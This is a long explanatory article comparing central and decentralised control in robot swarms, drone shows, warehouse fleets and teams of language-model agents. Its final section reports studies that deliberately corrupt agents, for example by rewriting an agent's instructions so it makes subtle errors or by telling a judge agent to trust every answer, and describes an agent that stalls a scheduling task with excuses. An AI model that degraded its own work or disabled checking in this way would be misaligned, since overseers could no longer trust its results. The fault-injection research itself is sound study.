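The hierarchy adds some delay. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, a 2025 follow-up in which a language model uses the brain's overview to help write new code for the group, puts the maximum delay in that overview at n + 1 steps, where n is the number of links between the brain and the furthest robot.

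The idea began with robots that physically join together. Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *Mergeable nervous systems for robots*, built round robots that grip one another and then act as one body under one brain. If a message takes a time τ to pass between neighbours and the furthest unit is L links from the brain, the whole body needs up to

2Lτ

to react, because the news has to travel up to the brain and the response has to travel back. With τ at 0.1 seconds, a ten-unit body with L = 5 reacts within a second.

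For the most compact bodies, Mathews and colleagues estimate L as the base-2 logarithm of the number of units, which would let a thousand units react in two seconds. This estimate is too low for large bodies on a flat floor. Only 1 + 3L(L + 1) round units fit within L links of the brain, so a thousand units need L = 18 and take 3.6 seconds to react. The delay grows with the width of the group, as it does for messages relayed across a swarm.

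These robots could also replace a failed brain. In one demonstration with eight units in a Y shape, the researchers made the brain fail. Its three neighbours detected that its regular signal had stopped, detached from it and became the brains of three separate robots, which then joined again under a single brain.

### How well the hierarchy recovers

Zhu and colleagues tested their version, in which the robots aren't physically joined, on five missions. The robots had to form a group from scattered positions, cross a field of obstacles, squeeze through a narrowing passage, choose the larger of two openings and rescue a lost robot. Each mission had at least five trials with up to 12 real drones and e-pucks, and 50 simulated trials with up to 75 robots. The robots completed the mission in every trial.

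The scaling tests were more demanding. Zhu and colleagues had groups of 5 to 250 simulated robots form a hierarchy, with 30 trials for each size:

| Robots | Trials that missed the time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 125 | None | 500 s |
| 130 to 215 | About 5% | 540 to 1,220 s |
| 220 to 250 | About 20% | 1,260 to 1,500 s |

The number of messages per robot almost stopped growing at about 50 robots, as expected from the argument from locality. But the time needed to form the hierarchy grew faster than the number of robots. Large groups also have more difficulty holding their positions, because each robot follows the one above it and can react only after that robot has moved. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the brain could reduce these position errors by announcing its route in advance.

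In the failure tests, each of 65 simulated robots had a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing during the mission. In the harsher setting, about 22 robots would survive on average, and the brain could be among those lost. In all 100 trials, the remaining robots reorganised and carried on, except for any that were stuck. The group also recovered every time all the robots lost their vision or their radio for up to 30 seconds, and it never left more than three robots behind.

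These results are impressive, but they leave out the faults that cause swarms the most trouble. Failed robots shut down and failed drones landed, so none of them kept sending misleading signals. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a brain that stays switched on and sends bad instructions, which could mislead every robot below it.

Robots also need the right equipment to replace each other. The ground robots in these experiments relied on the drones to sense their surroundings. When a drone failed in the real trials, some of the ground robots below it lost contact with the group, although the rest could continue. A group with only two or three drones can therefore have little redundancy, even if every robot can in principle become the brain.

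Zhu and colleagues didn't run a plain swarm or a centralised team on the same missions, so their results don't show how much the hierarchy improves on either. Jamshidpey's study provides part of that comparison, but five of its six authors also worked on the hierarchy, and it included no drone failures, which would have tested the hierarchy's main claimed advantage. Tests by an independent group would be more convincing.

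### Covering a building nobody has mapped

*On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (Meriaux, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares a central planner with a much better decentralised method. Robots entered an unmapped simulated building one at a time and had to spread out until they could see all of it, without breaking the chain of sight lines that connected them. The researchers tested most of the methods in 1,500 cases, using five starting points in each of 300 buildings.

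The central planner sends a robot to nearly every corner that juts into the open space, because robots at those corners can together see everything. In the decentralised method, all the robots head for the same point on the edge of the explored area. They share their next moves, and a robot stays put if moving would break the chain or lose sight of explored ground. When the group gets stuck, another robot enters.

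Both methods consistently covered the whole building. The central planner needed about 3,100 fewer steps on average. The decentralised method finished with about four fewer robots and used about 79 fewer at its peak, so it would be the better choice if robots were expensive and finishing quickly mattered little.

The decentralised method needs fewer robots mainly because its robots keep rearranging themselves, while the central planner's robots stay at their corners. The lack of a coordinator matters less, since a central computer that received all the robots' observations could run the same rules and save just as many robots. The decentralised robots also share what they see with the whole group, so they have far more information than robots in a strict swarm.

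Results depended heavily on the method used, for both centralised and decentralised control. Meriaux and colleagues tested four methods of each kind, and only two centralised methods and one decentralised method reliably covered the buildings. The decentralised failures included robots steered by virtual forces, which got stuck when the forces balanced, and two learned controllers that failed in unfamiliar buildings. Central control would have looked much better in a study that used one of these to represent decentralised control. Meriaux and colleagues didn't test what happens when the central controller fails.

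### Losing half the drones without warning

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) tests a task in which failures matter more. Simulated drones had to form a picture, such as a star or a heart, while communicating over a short-range radio that lost some messages. Drones could vanish at any moment without notice, and the others had no count of how many were left.

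Each drone claims one position in the picture, keeps renewing its claim, and passes lists of claims to its neighbours. A claim that isn't renewed fades away, so when a drone is destroyed, its position becomes free without anyone having to detect or report the failure. If two drones claim the same position, the stronger claim wins, or the closer drone if the claims are about equally strong. The positions also have a fixed order of priority, chosen so that the first 20 or the first 50 always spread over the whole picture. This lets the drones draw a recognisable shape without counting themselves.

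In the hardest conditions, the drones formed the picture in 95% to 99% of runs. At normal difficulty, they restored it in 96% to 100% of runs after losing half the drones. The method also worked with 300 drones. A centralised planner with full information was faster, but it was an idealised benchmark. A real coordinator would have to use the same unreliable radio to find out which drones were missing.

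To check that the comparison between decentralised methods was fair, Horaira also gave the strongest rival the same fading claims and the same budget for tuning its settings. The rival was then at least as reliable as Horaira's own method and repaired the picture faster, but it did worse on unfamiliar shapes. He concludes that the fading claims and the tuning made the difference and that the random choices borrowed from ant algorithms added nothing, although they would have seemed to help if the rival had been left untuned.

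The drones that failed in these tests stopped working completely, as in Zhu's experiments. A drone that could no longer fly to its position but kept renewing its claim to it would be harder to replace. Horaira's rules partly address this by making a drone give up its position if it makes no progress for a while.

### Partial centralisation in other machines

Pan, Wang and Ayanian (2025), in *Hierarchical Trajectory (Re)Planning for a Large Scale Swarm*, use a different kind of hybrid to fly drones through clutter to separate goals. A high-level planner divides the space into cells and chooses which cells each drone will pass through. Separate planners then work out the routes within each cell at the same time. Decentralised planners are fast, but their drones can block each other permanently. A single central planner avoids this but becomes too slow as drones are added. The hybrid succeeded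 about as often as a central planner that planned everything in advance, and it was fast enough to replan during flight for 142 simulated drones in 12 cells. The researchers also flew 24 real drones.

In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) found a similar compromise in a single simulated body, a row of suckers joined by springs that learns to crawl by trial and error. Central control made the crawler faster and more robust to sucker failures than letting each sucker control itself. The usual argument for swarms predicts that central control would be less robust, but the controller itself never failed in these simulations.

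Central control required much more learning, however. A sucker with its own controller has to learn only eight values, one for each combination of four spring states and two actions. A central controller for 12 suckers and 11 springs has to learn a value for each combination of 2¹¹ spring states and 2¹² sets of actions, about 8.4 million in all. Dividing the body among a few control centres gave nearly the same speed and robustness with much less learning. Robots in a team can drift apart or lose radio contact, unlike a crawler's suckers, so teams may need a different balance of central and local control.

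## When does central control do better?

Central control tends to do better when a coordinator can reach every robot quickly and reliably, and when someone has to know beforehand what each robot will do. The largest robot fleets in use today meet both conditions and rely heavily on central planning. The case for swarms is stronger where messages to a coordinator arrive late or not at all, but very few swarms have worked in such places outside experiments.

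### A swarm researcher changes his mind

In *Drone swarms*, Gábor Vásárhelyi (2026) describes how his group at Eötvös University in Hungary developed drones that flock like birds. The group flew 50 to 100 drones outdoors without a central controller and simulated up to 5,000. He writes that they "blindly believed" decentralisation was the only future for large groups of drones. In 2015 they founded a company to sell the technology, but there was never real demand for it. Customers wanted drone shows, so the company began staging them and later developed Skybrush, an open-source program for controlling the shows.

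Operators like central control partly because it is predictable. In a drone show, each drone follows its own path on a fixed schedule, so the operator can repeat the flight exactly and notice any drone that strays. In a decentralised group, the operator sets the goal and the drones compute the details in flight. Vásárhelyi says this can make operators, authorities and customers more anxious.

The predictability of central control also helps with certification. Engineers can more easily test one program that makes all the decisions than the combined effects of hundreds of drones reacting to one another, and they can more easily trace the cause if something goes wrong.

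Central control can also cost less, because drones that don't exchange messages or make complex decisions need less equipment. If autonomy added $100 to the price of each drone, a fleet of 20,000 would cost $2 million more, which would buy many standby computers. Finally, a planner that has information about the whole group can save time and energy in ways that no single drone could work out.

Vásárhelyi also disputes part of the usual case for swarms. He considers scaling up a decentralised group among the hardest problems in the field, even though it has no central computer to overload, because many local reactions can add up to chaotic behaviour. He points out that centralised systems can have redundancy too.

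He is chief executive of the company, CollMot Robotics, so he has a commercial interest in central control. But he spent years working on the alternative, and a founder who says his first product didn't sell is fairly credible. However, his essay doesn't include a trial of both designs on the same task. Weak demand shows what customers preferred, which may differ from what would have worked best.

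Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, wrote that nobody had reported a commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm. Dorigo and colleagues said much the same in 2020 and expected the first civil uses, in farming and infrastructure inspection, by 2030.

Kegeleirs and Birattari, who work on swarms at IRIDIA, attribute much of the problem to equipment. The small robots that most laboratories use have noisy sensors and unreliable motors. In foraging experiments they typically don't carry real objects, and software that works on one type of robot may fail on another. If equipment is the main obstacle, better robots could make swarms more practical. But Kegeleirs and Birattari also report that regulators hesitate because they can't be sure how a swarm will behave or why it makes its decisions. This agrees with Vásárhelyi's experience.

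### How central are the largest fleets?

On 3 February 2026, EHang flew 22,580 drones over a park in Hefei, China, from a single computer. Only about 25 failed to take off, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). In September 2024, the record for a single computer was 10,197 drones. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* lists a larger flight of 33,615 drones in Dujiangyan, China, on 20 May 2026.

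Guinness World Records describes the control of the Dujiangyan fleet as "distributed". In large drone shows, DroneXL explains, this usually means several computers each directing part of the fleet, not a swarm. The drones handle basic flying themselves, such as staying level and holding their position in the wind, but they don't choose their own paths.

The difficulty of controlling a fleet probably grows more slowly with its size than the exponential rate DroneXL suggests. Checking every pair of 22,580 drones for collisions takes about 255 million checks for each moment of the show. This number grows with the square of the fleet size, but the planner can reduce it a lot by dividing the sky into blocks and comparing only drones in the same or neighbouring blocks. If the drones keep a fixed minimum distance apart, the work then grows roughly in proportion to their number. A central coordinator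 can therefore save work by considering only nearby drones, as a swarm does, and in a drone show it can do most of the planning before take-off.

Drone shows suit central control very well. The designers know every move in advance, the sky is clear and the drones stay close to the operator. Individual failures hardly matter, since losing 25 drones removes only about 0.1% of the dots in the picture. The shows' success is therefore weak evidence that central control would work in jobs where conditions change or every robot matters.

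Warehouses are a harder test because new orders keep arriving. Amazon's head of robotics, Scott Dresser, said in October 2026 that the company had more than a million robots, most of which move goods, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). They are spread across more than 300 facilities, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*, an average of at most about 3,300 robots each. Amazon says a single system coordinates thousands of mobile robots in one building.

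The design goes back to Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how Kiva's robots lift whole shelving units and carry them to workers, who pick out the items. A central program called the Job Manager decides which robot takes which shelf to which worker. A separate program for each robot then plans its route and the order of its stops. This is hybrid control rather than a swarm, because each robot's program can look up the location of any shelf in the building.

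Wurman and colleagues say that the system has no single point of failure, because one broken robot doesn't stop the whole floor as a broken conveyor belt would. This is fair for the robots, but they get all their work from the Job Manager. If it failed without a standby, the robots would presumably finish their current tasks and stop.

The Kiva system also coped with at least one surprise, when an electrician had to drive a large lifting platform onto the floor of a working warehouse. Staff had to mark the area as closed in the software, but the robots then drove around it and kept the workers supplied without anyone writing a new plan.

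Amazon has since added more central information while leaving much of the route planning to individual robots. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes a program that plans each robot's path without accounting for the others, because planning all the paths together would take too long. A neural network now forecasts delays at every point on the floor over the next minute, so each robot's planner can avoid the slow places. In simulations of package sorting, this raised throughput by 4.4%.

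A newer set of models, DeepFleet, makes similar forecasts from the records of hundreds of thousands of robots. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, says the models help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, and make the fleets 10% more efficient. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, states that a "centralized coordinator" issues the robots' tasks.

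### Good routes instead of perfect ones

On a grid, a robot can move to one of four neighbouring cells or wait. Ten robots have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations of next moves, and a hundred robots have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. A good planning algorithm can skip most of these combinations, but finding the best set of routes is still NP-hard.

Wurman and colleagues had practical reasons not to look for a perfect plan. Customers order all day, a large warehouse may have tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of possible bins, and people at the stations work at unpredictable speeds. A perfect plan would soon be out of date. The Job Manager instead makes quick decisions one at a time. When it chooses a shelf, for example, it weighs the shelf's distance against the number of needed products it holds.

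Planners that accept good routes can handle far more robots. One of the most successful is PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), which plans a single step at a time:

1. Each robot has a priority, which rises while the robot is on its way and drops when it reaches its goal.
2. The planner starts with the robot that has the highest priority and ranks the cells it could occupy next by their distance from its goal.
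3. It gives the robot the best cell that no other robot has claimed, as long as two robots don't swap places.
4. If a robot that hasn't chosen yet is in that cell, it inherits the first robot's priority and has to choose its own next cell immediately. It may have to push another robot in the same way.
5. If it can't get out of the way, the first robot tries its next-best cell.
6. When every robot has a cell, they all move at once, and the planner starts again.

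Suppose robot A needs to move east into a cell where robot B is waiting to go west. The two can't swap places, so the planner sends B north into a free cell. A then moves east, and B can continue west on a later step. If B were at the end of a dead-end aisle, it would have no free cell to move into, and A would have to wait or turn aside.

The planner considers at most five cells for each robot, so a step takes at most 500 checks for 100 robots and 50,000 checks for 10,000 robots. Each robot is guaranteed to reach its goal eventually if every pair of neighbouring cells on the map lies on a loop, but not if the map has dead ends.

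PIBT's main weakness is that it doesn't look ahead, so it can send robots towards a jam that is forming several aisles away. In *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a neural network that suggests each robot's next move, and used a rule like PIBT to prevent collisions. In simulations on six maps with up to 10,000 robots, robots using this method completed 16% more tasks on average than those using the best search-based planners. The method also beat the winner of a 2023 competition that gave planners one second to choose each step.

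Simulations have progressed quickly. In 2020, VentureBeat reported on a planner from the University of Southern California and Amazon that could handle up to 1,000 robots. Real warehouses are harder to plan for because robots take time to speed up, slow down and turn. *DeepFleet* says that standard planners, including PIBT, work well with simplified robots but are hard to scale when the model includes these details. This may be why MIT News (2024) reported that even the best algorithms had trouble keeping up with 800 robots in a real warehouse, although simulated fleets were already larger. Jiang and colleagues' trial used ten real robots alongside 100 virtual ones.

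Locality also helped Amazon's forecasts. *DeepFleet* compares four models that predict where robots will be over the next minute, using a week of data from seven warehouse floors. The table shows three of them:

| What the model uses | Parameters | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's 30 nearest neighbours and nearby objects | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
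| Each robot plus the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| The whole floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 m | 187% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model also had the most training data. But it suggests that what happens to a robot in the next minute depends mainly on what is near it. This local dependence makes swarms possible, and a central computer can also use it to reduce computation.

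### A coordinator can run any local rule

PIBT can also run without a coordinator, because each robot needs to exchange messages only with nearby robots. Conversely, a central computer can run any local rule. If the computer receives everything the robots sense, it can work out what each robot would do under the rule and order it to do that. The best central controller can therefore never do worse than the best swarm, as long as information and orders travel instantly, nothing fails and computing power is unlimited.

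Let oᵢ be everything robot i has sensed. A swarm rule without messages chooses robot i's action from oᵢ alone, while a central rule can use o₁, …, o_N. Every swarm rule is therefore also a possible central rule, one that ignores most of this information. This is still true when robots exchange messages, because the central computer can simulate the messages.

This argument also applies when less communication improves a swarm, as it did for Talamali's Kilobots, because a coordinator could imitate a short communication range by ignoring reports from distant robots. The argument compares only the best central planner with the best swarm, so a poor central planner can still perform worse than a good swarm.

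Suppose two robots share a bridge that only one can cross at a time. In each round, each robot has an even chance of carrying a load and can sense only its own load. The pair scores a point if a loaded robot crosses alone, and nothing if both try to cross. A coordinator that has information about both loads can send one loaded robot across whenever there is one, so the pair averages 0.75 points a round.

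Without messages, the robots can average at most 0.5. If each crosses whenever it has a load, they block each other in a quarter of the rounds. If only one crosses, the other's loads stay where they are.

Now suppose the coordinator sometimes loses contact with both robots, and they wait until it returns. If this happens in a share p of the rounds, the average falls to 0.75 × (1 − p). The local rule is then better if contact fails more than a third of the time. But if the robots use the local rule whenever they lose contact, they average

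0.75 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p

which is never below 0.5 and never below the score of a coordinator without this fallback. The robots could also reach 0.75 with no coordinator at all, by telling each other about their loads. The coordinator's advantage in this example comes entirely from sharing information.

### Why separate information makes planning hard

Without free communication, even finding the best local rules can be extremely difficult. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They studied agents that share one score, while each receives its own incomplete information and acts on that alone. The question is whether any set of rules can reach a given average score within a fixed number of steps. The difficulty depends on who has the information:

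| Who decides | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| One controller that can observe the whole situation | A computer can solve it in polynomial time |
| One controller with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete: a reasonable amount of memory is enough, but the time is probably exponential |
| Two or more agents, each with its own incomplete information | NEXP-complete: polynomial time is provably impossible, and the time may be doubly exponential |

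(Polynomial time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Exponential time may double whenever the problem grows by one unit. If the time is doubly exponential, even its number of digits grows exponentially.)

This is because a single controller can condense everything it has learned into a probability for each possible situation and choose the best action for those probabilities. Two agents have no such shared summary. In the bridge example, whether the second robot should cross with a load depends on what the first robot does when it has one. The second robot can't sense whether the first has a load, so the designer has to choose both robots' rules together.

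This gets much worse in longer tasks. If a robot receives one of two readings at each step, there are about a million possible sequences of readings after 20 steps. Its rule must give an action for each sequence, and the best action depends on the other robot's whole rule.

The result is about how hard it is to find the best rules in the worst case, so it doesn't show that swarms are impractical. Designers look for rules that are good enough, and simple rules can run on very cheap robots. The proof doesn't apply if agents can freely share everything they sense, because they then have the same information as a single controller.

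The first row of the table also makes central control look easier than it is. Its bound on planning time is polynomial in the number of possible situations, which grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells can be arranged in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways. This is why warehouse planners use shortcuts such as PIBT even when every robot's position is known.

### Which conditions favour which design?

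In practice, the choice depends on how far a job departs from the ideal conditions of the imitation argument, and on what the robots' owner has to pay for and guarantee:

| Condition | Central control is stronger if | A swarm is stronger if |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a coordinator | It is fast and reliable | It is slow, often fails or faces jamming |
| Area covered | One radio network can cover it | Distance, rock or water blocks the signal |
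| Coupling between tasks | One robot's choice affects robots far away | Robots affect only their neighbours |
| Predictability | Most events are known in advance or leave time to replan | Local surprises need an immediate response |
| Certification | Someone must approve each robot's path | Approving the area and the goal is enough |
| Cost per robot | Simple robots can rely on shared infrastructure | The infrastructure would cost more than onboard autonomy |

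Within one job, these conditions can favour central control for some decisions and local control for others. Two warehouse robots half a metre apart, each moving toward the other at one metre a second, will collide in a quarter of a second. If the coordinator takes half a second to respond, the robots have to brake by themselves. But it has plenty of time to choose which robot should fetch an item two minutes away.

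Vásárhelyi therefore recommends a hybrid for most practical systems. Robots would handle last-minute collision avoidance, local conflicts and tasks that require them to adapt together, while as much of the rest as possible would stay under predictable central control. Kegeleirs and Birattari also think swarms should use central components where they help, and complain that a strict definition of a swarm discourages researchers from trying them.

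Central control tends to help more when robots' tasks are coupled, so that what one robot does affects the others. In an open field, two robots picking weeds a hundred metres apart hardly affect each other, so a coordinator adds little once it has divided up the field. In a crowded warehouse, a robot that blocks one aisle can delay others across the floor, and central planning greatly raised output in the simulations with narrow aisles. A customer's order can also link robots that never meet, because the box can't leave until the last item arrives.

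Central control can still work when unexpected problems arise. In early 2025, Amazon's Vulcan robot arms passed about 19% of requests to human workers because they couldn't plan a way to pick the item, according to Huxiu. Some shelves then had to make an extra trip, which takes time, but the coordinator can send a shelf to another station because it still has a link to every robot.

Centrally controlled teams are currently much easier to certify than swarms, although this could change. Kegeleirs and Birattari explain that early methods for proving what a swarm will do become unmanageable as robots are added, because the number of possible combined states grows very quickly. Some newer methods scale better but often don't connect well with practical simulation and testing, and others need a lot of expertise. A regulator might still accept a swarm in a closed mine sooner than one flying over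 a crowd.

Either approach can be cheaper. Swarm researchers often expect their robots to be cheap and expendable, while Vásárhelyi says central control makes each drone cheaper. They probably have different jobs in mind. A robot that wanders at random and collects items needs very little equipment, but a drone that has to avoid other drones without help needs good sensors and must handle its own emergencies. Central control needs radio coverage and often a positioning system, which may be affordable in one building but not over hundreds of square kilometres of forest.

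### Under water, underground and under jamming

The case for local control is perhaps clearest underwater. Radio signals fade within a few metres in seawater, so robots that need a longer range usually communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. Sending a report to a ship three kilometres away and getting a reply takes four seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for an exchange with a neighbour 15 metres away.

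Sound channels also carry little data. If each report takes half a second and the robots have to take turns, a hundred robots need 50 seconds to report once each. In that time, a current of one metre a second could carry a drifting robot 50 metres.

So far, underwater swarms have mostly been research projects. In *Implicit coordination for 3D underwater collective behaviors in a fish-inspired robot swarm*, Berlinger, Gauci and Nagpal (2021) tested seven robot fish in a laboratory tank. The fish used cameras to track the blue lights on their neighbours, and could gather, spread out and circle together without a coordinator. The method worked in clear water over short distances, but murky water would shorten the range at which the robots can see each other.

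Rock blocks radio signals, so robots underground often lose contact with the surface. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto and colleagues, 2022) describes robots that explored tunnels and caves in a competition run by the US defence research agency. Each robot could map its surroundings and keep exploring when out of contact. When the link returned, a base station combined the maps, and a human supervisor could give new instructions. The robots also dropped radio relays to extend the network. This is good evidence that robots underground need to make their own decisions, but the team was a small hybrid of local and central control, not a swarm.

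Local control has a similar advantage under jamming, because short links resist it better than long ones. The best evidence of actual use comes from the war in Ukraine. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. People chose the target, and the drones determined among themselves which would strike first and adapted if one ran low on battery.

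Groups of three are too small to test scalability, and wartime reports don't show how the same drones would have performed under central control. The largest groups of military drones are still centrally controlled, according to Vásárhelyi.

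## Do teams of language-model agents show the same pattern?

Teams of language-model agents show only part of the same pattern. Like robot teams, they lose effort to coordination, and an error that reaches every agent does far more harm than one that starts in a single agent. But in the most detailed comparison, decentralised and centralised teams succeeded about equally often, and the type of task mattered more than the team's structure.

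A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal in steps. It might search the web, read the results and then run code. Agents in a team exchange written messages, usually in ordinary language.

### What carries over from robots

Several questions about robot teams also apply to teams of language-model agents: who sends messages to whom, how one agent's error reaches the others and how much effort coordination takes. The agents can't block each other physically, and radio range doesn't limit them to communicating with their neighbours. Their scarce resource is the amount of text they can process. Each agent has to condense its findings into messages, which lose some of the detail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

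Language-model agents can also check whether a message makes sense, which a robot that only averages its neighbours' values can't do. This may be why *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found them more reliable than traditional agents when some group members were Byzantine.

Companies also use the word "swarm" more loosely than roboticists do. In some products sold as "agent swarms", one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the job, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. This is centralised control, however many agents take part. A buyer can check whether a product is really a swarm by asking which agent, if any, assigns the work and what happens if that agent fails.

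### One agent or a team?

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four types of team on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, so there were 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The teams worked as follows:

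- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and their answers go into one final output without any comparison or vote.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds, each with all the others, and try to reach a consensus.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds, checks their work and combines it.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other some messages.

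The independent agents never interact, so they are not a swarm. The decentralised team is the closest to a swarm, but each of its agents receives messages from the whole team.

The table shows how much each team's success rate differed from the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's rate:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
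| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth benchmark, which tests work at a computer's command line, independent agents gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%.

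Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study news, company filings and operations at the same time, but the steps in the planning tasks have to be done in order. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted it. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

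Kim and colleagues tried to give every design the same amount of computation, but their figures suggest that the teams used more. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while a decentralised team could take 27 and the agents in a centralised team could take 45. Centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so they must have used about three times as many tokens. This strengthens the evidence that teams do worse at planning and weakens the evidence that they do better at financial analysis.

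As with robots, adding agents can help at first and then hurt. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns a team of n agents needs is

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. The formula is shaky, though, because it comes from averages for different designs. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns on average and three debating agents took 26.1, so the design matters a great deal even when the number of agents is the same. The peak at seven agents also suggests that the limit isn't always three or four.

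### What does error amplification measure?

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the record of each run. They don't measure how many more tasks a team fails than a single agent does. The single agent failed 53% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often.

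The last column below gives each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report:

| Design | Error amplification | Success rate | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

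Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Decentralised teams had nearly twice the error amplification of centralised ones, yet they succeeded slightly more often. The figure for independent agents is also hard to attribute to poor coordination, since those agents don't coordinate. Their errors reached the final output because nothing checked them, and a majority vote might have removed some.

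Kim and colleagues also tested whether error amplification predicts success. They fitted a regression, an equation that estimates the success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools, the coordination measures and other factors. Error amplification was not a significant predictor by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). It was significant in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), which suggests that designs with high amplification do worse on tasks that a single agent already does well.

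The regression had little chance of separating the effect of error amplification from the effects of the other four coordination measures. Each of the five measures has one fixed value per design across all benchmarks, and there are only five designs.

The equation also explains only about 37% of the variation in success when tested on configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the other terms, including every coordination measure, added almost nothing to R². The full equation was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out.

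Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their regression supports this ceiling less well than they suggest. The term that represents it, which combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after they allow for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The success rate by itself is still a significant predictor, but this shows only that teams tend to do well where a single agent does well. Decentralised teams also did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

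### Faulty agents and faulty judges

Kim and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally, but in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The tasks were coding, mathematics, translation and judging text.

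| Structure | Who talks to whom | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others, which also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All the agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues report the same ranking for both models they tested and both ways of creating errors. However, in their conclusion they give drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams, depending on the method. The average is no better than the 10.5% drop for flat teams, so the advantage of hierarchies is uncertain.

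Redundancy may also explain part of the result. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that receives several answers to the same question and can choose among them. As with robots, a fair test would give the other teams the same number of answers to each question.

The faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a worker, never the judge or critic that produced the final result. This is like testing a centrally controlled robot team without switching off the coordinator. When Huang and colleagues made the task-giver faulty in one flat and one linear system, coding scores were four to five points lower than with a faulty worker.

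In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a team in which one agent answered questions about tables and a judge, the team's main protection against errors, sent wrong answers back for correction. They corrupted the judge by telling it to trust every answer, and inserted errors into the other agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the team then solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before.

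With a working judge, the same design still solved more than 89% of those tasks when Jia and colleagues inserted errors into its plans, while a linear team that wrote code fell as low as 44%. The two teams did different kinds of tasks, so their structure may not explain the whole gap.

Checking doesn't require a central agent, however. Huang and colleagues found that inserted errors cut a linear coding team's score from 76.2 to 40.9. Telling each agent to challenge the messages it received was alone enough to raise the score to 72.0. Adding an inspector that reviewed every message raised it further, to 73.8.

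One unhelpful agent can also hold up a group without making any factual errors. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents tried to schedule a meeting while one of them replied promptly but kept making excuses. With one model, the organiser's agent often booked the meeting and then cancelled it. With another, it often left the meeting unbooked while waiting for a person to decide. A robot with dead motors and a working radio anchors a swarm in a similar way.

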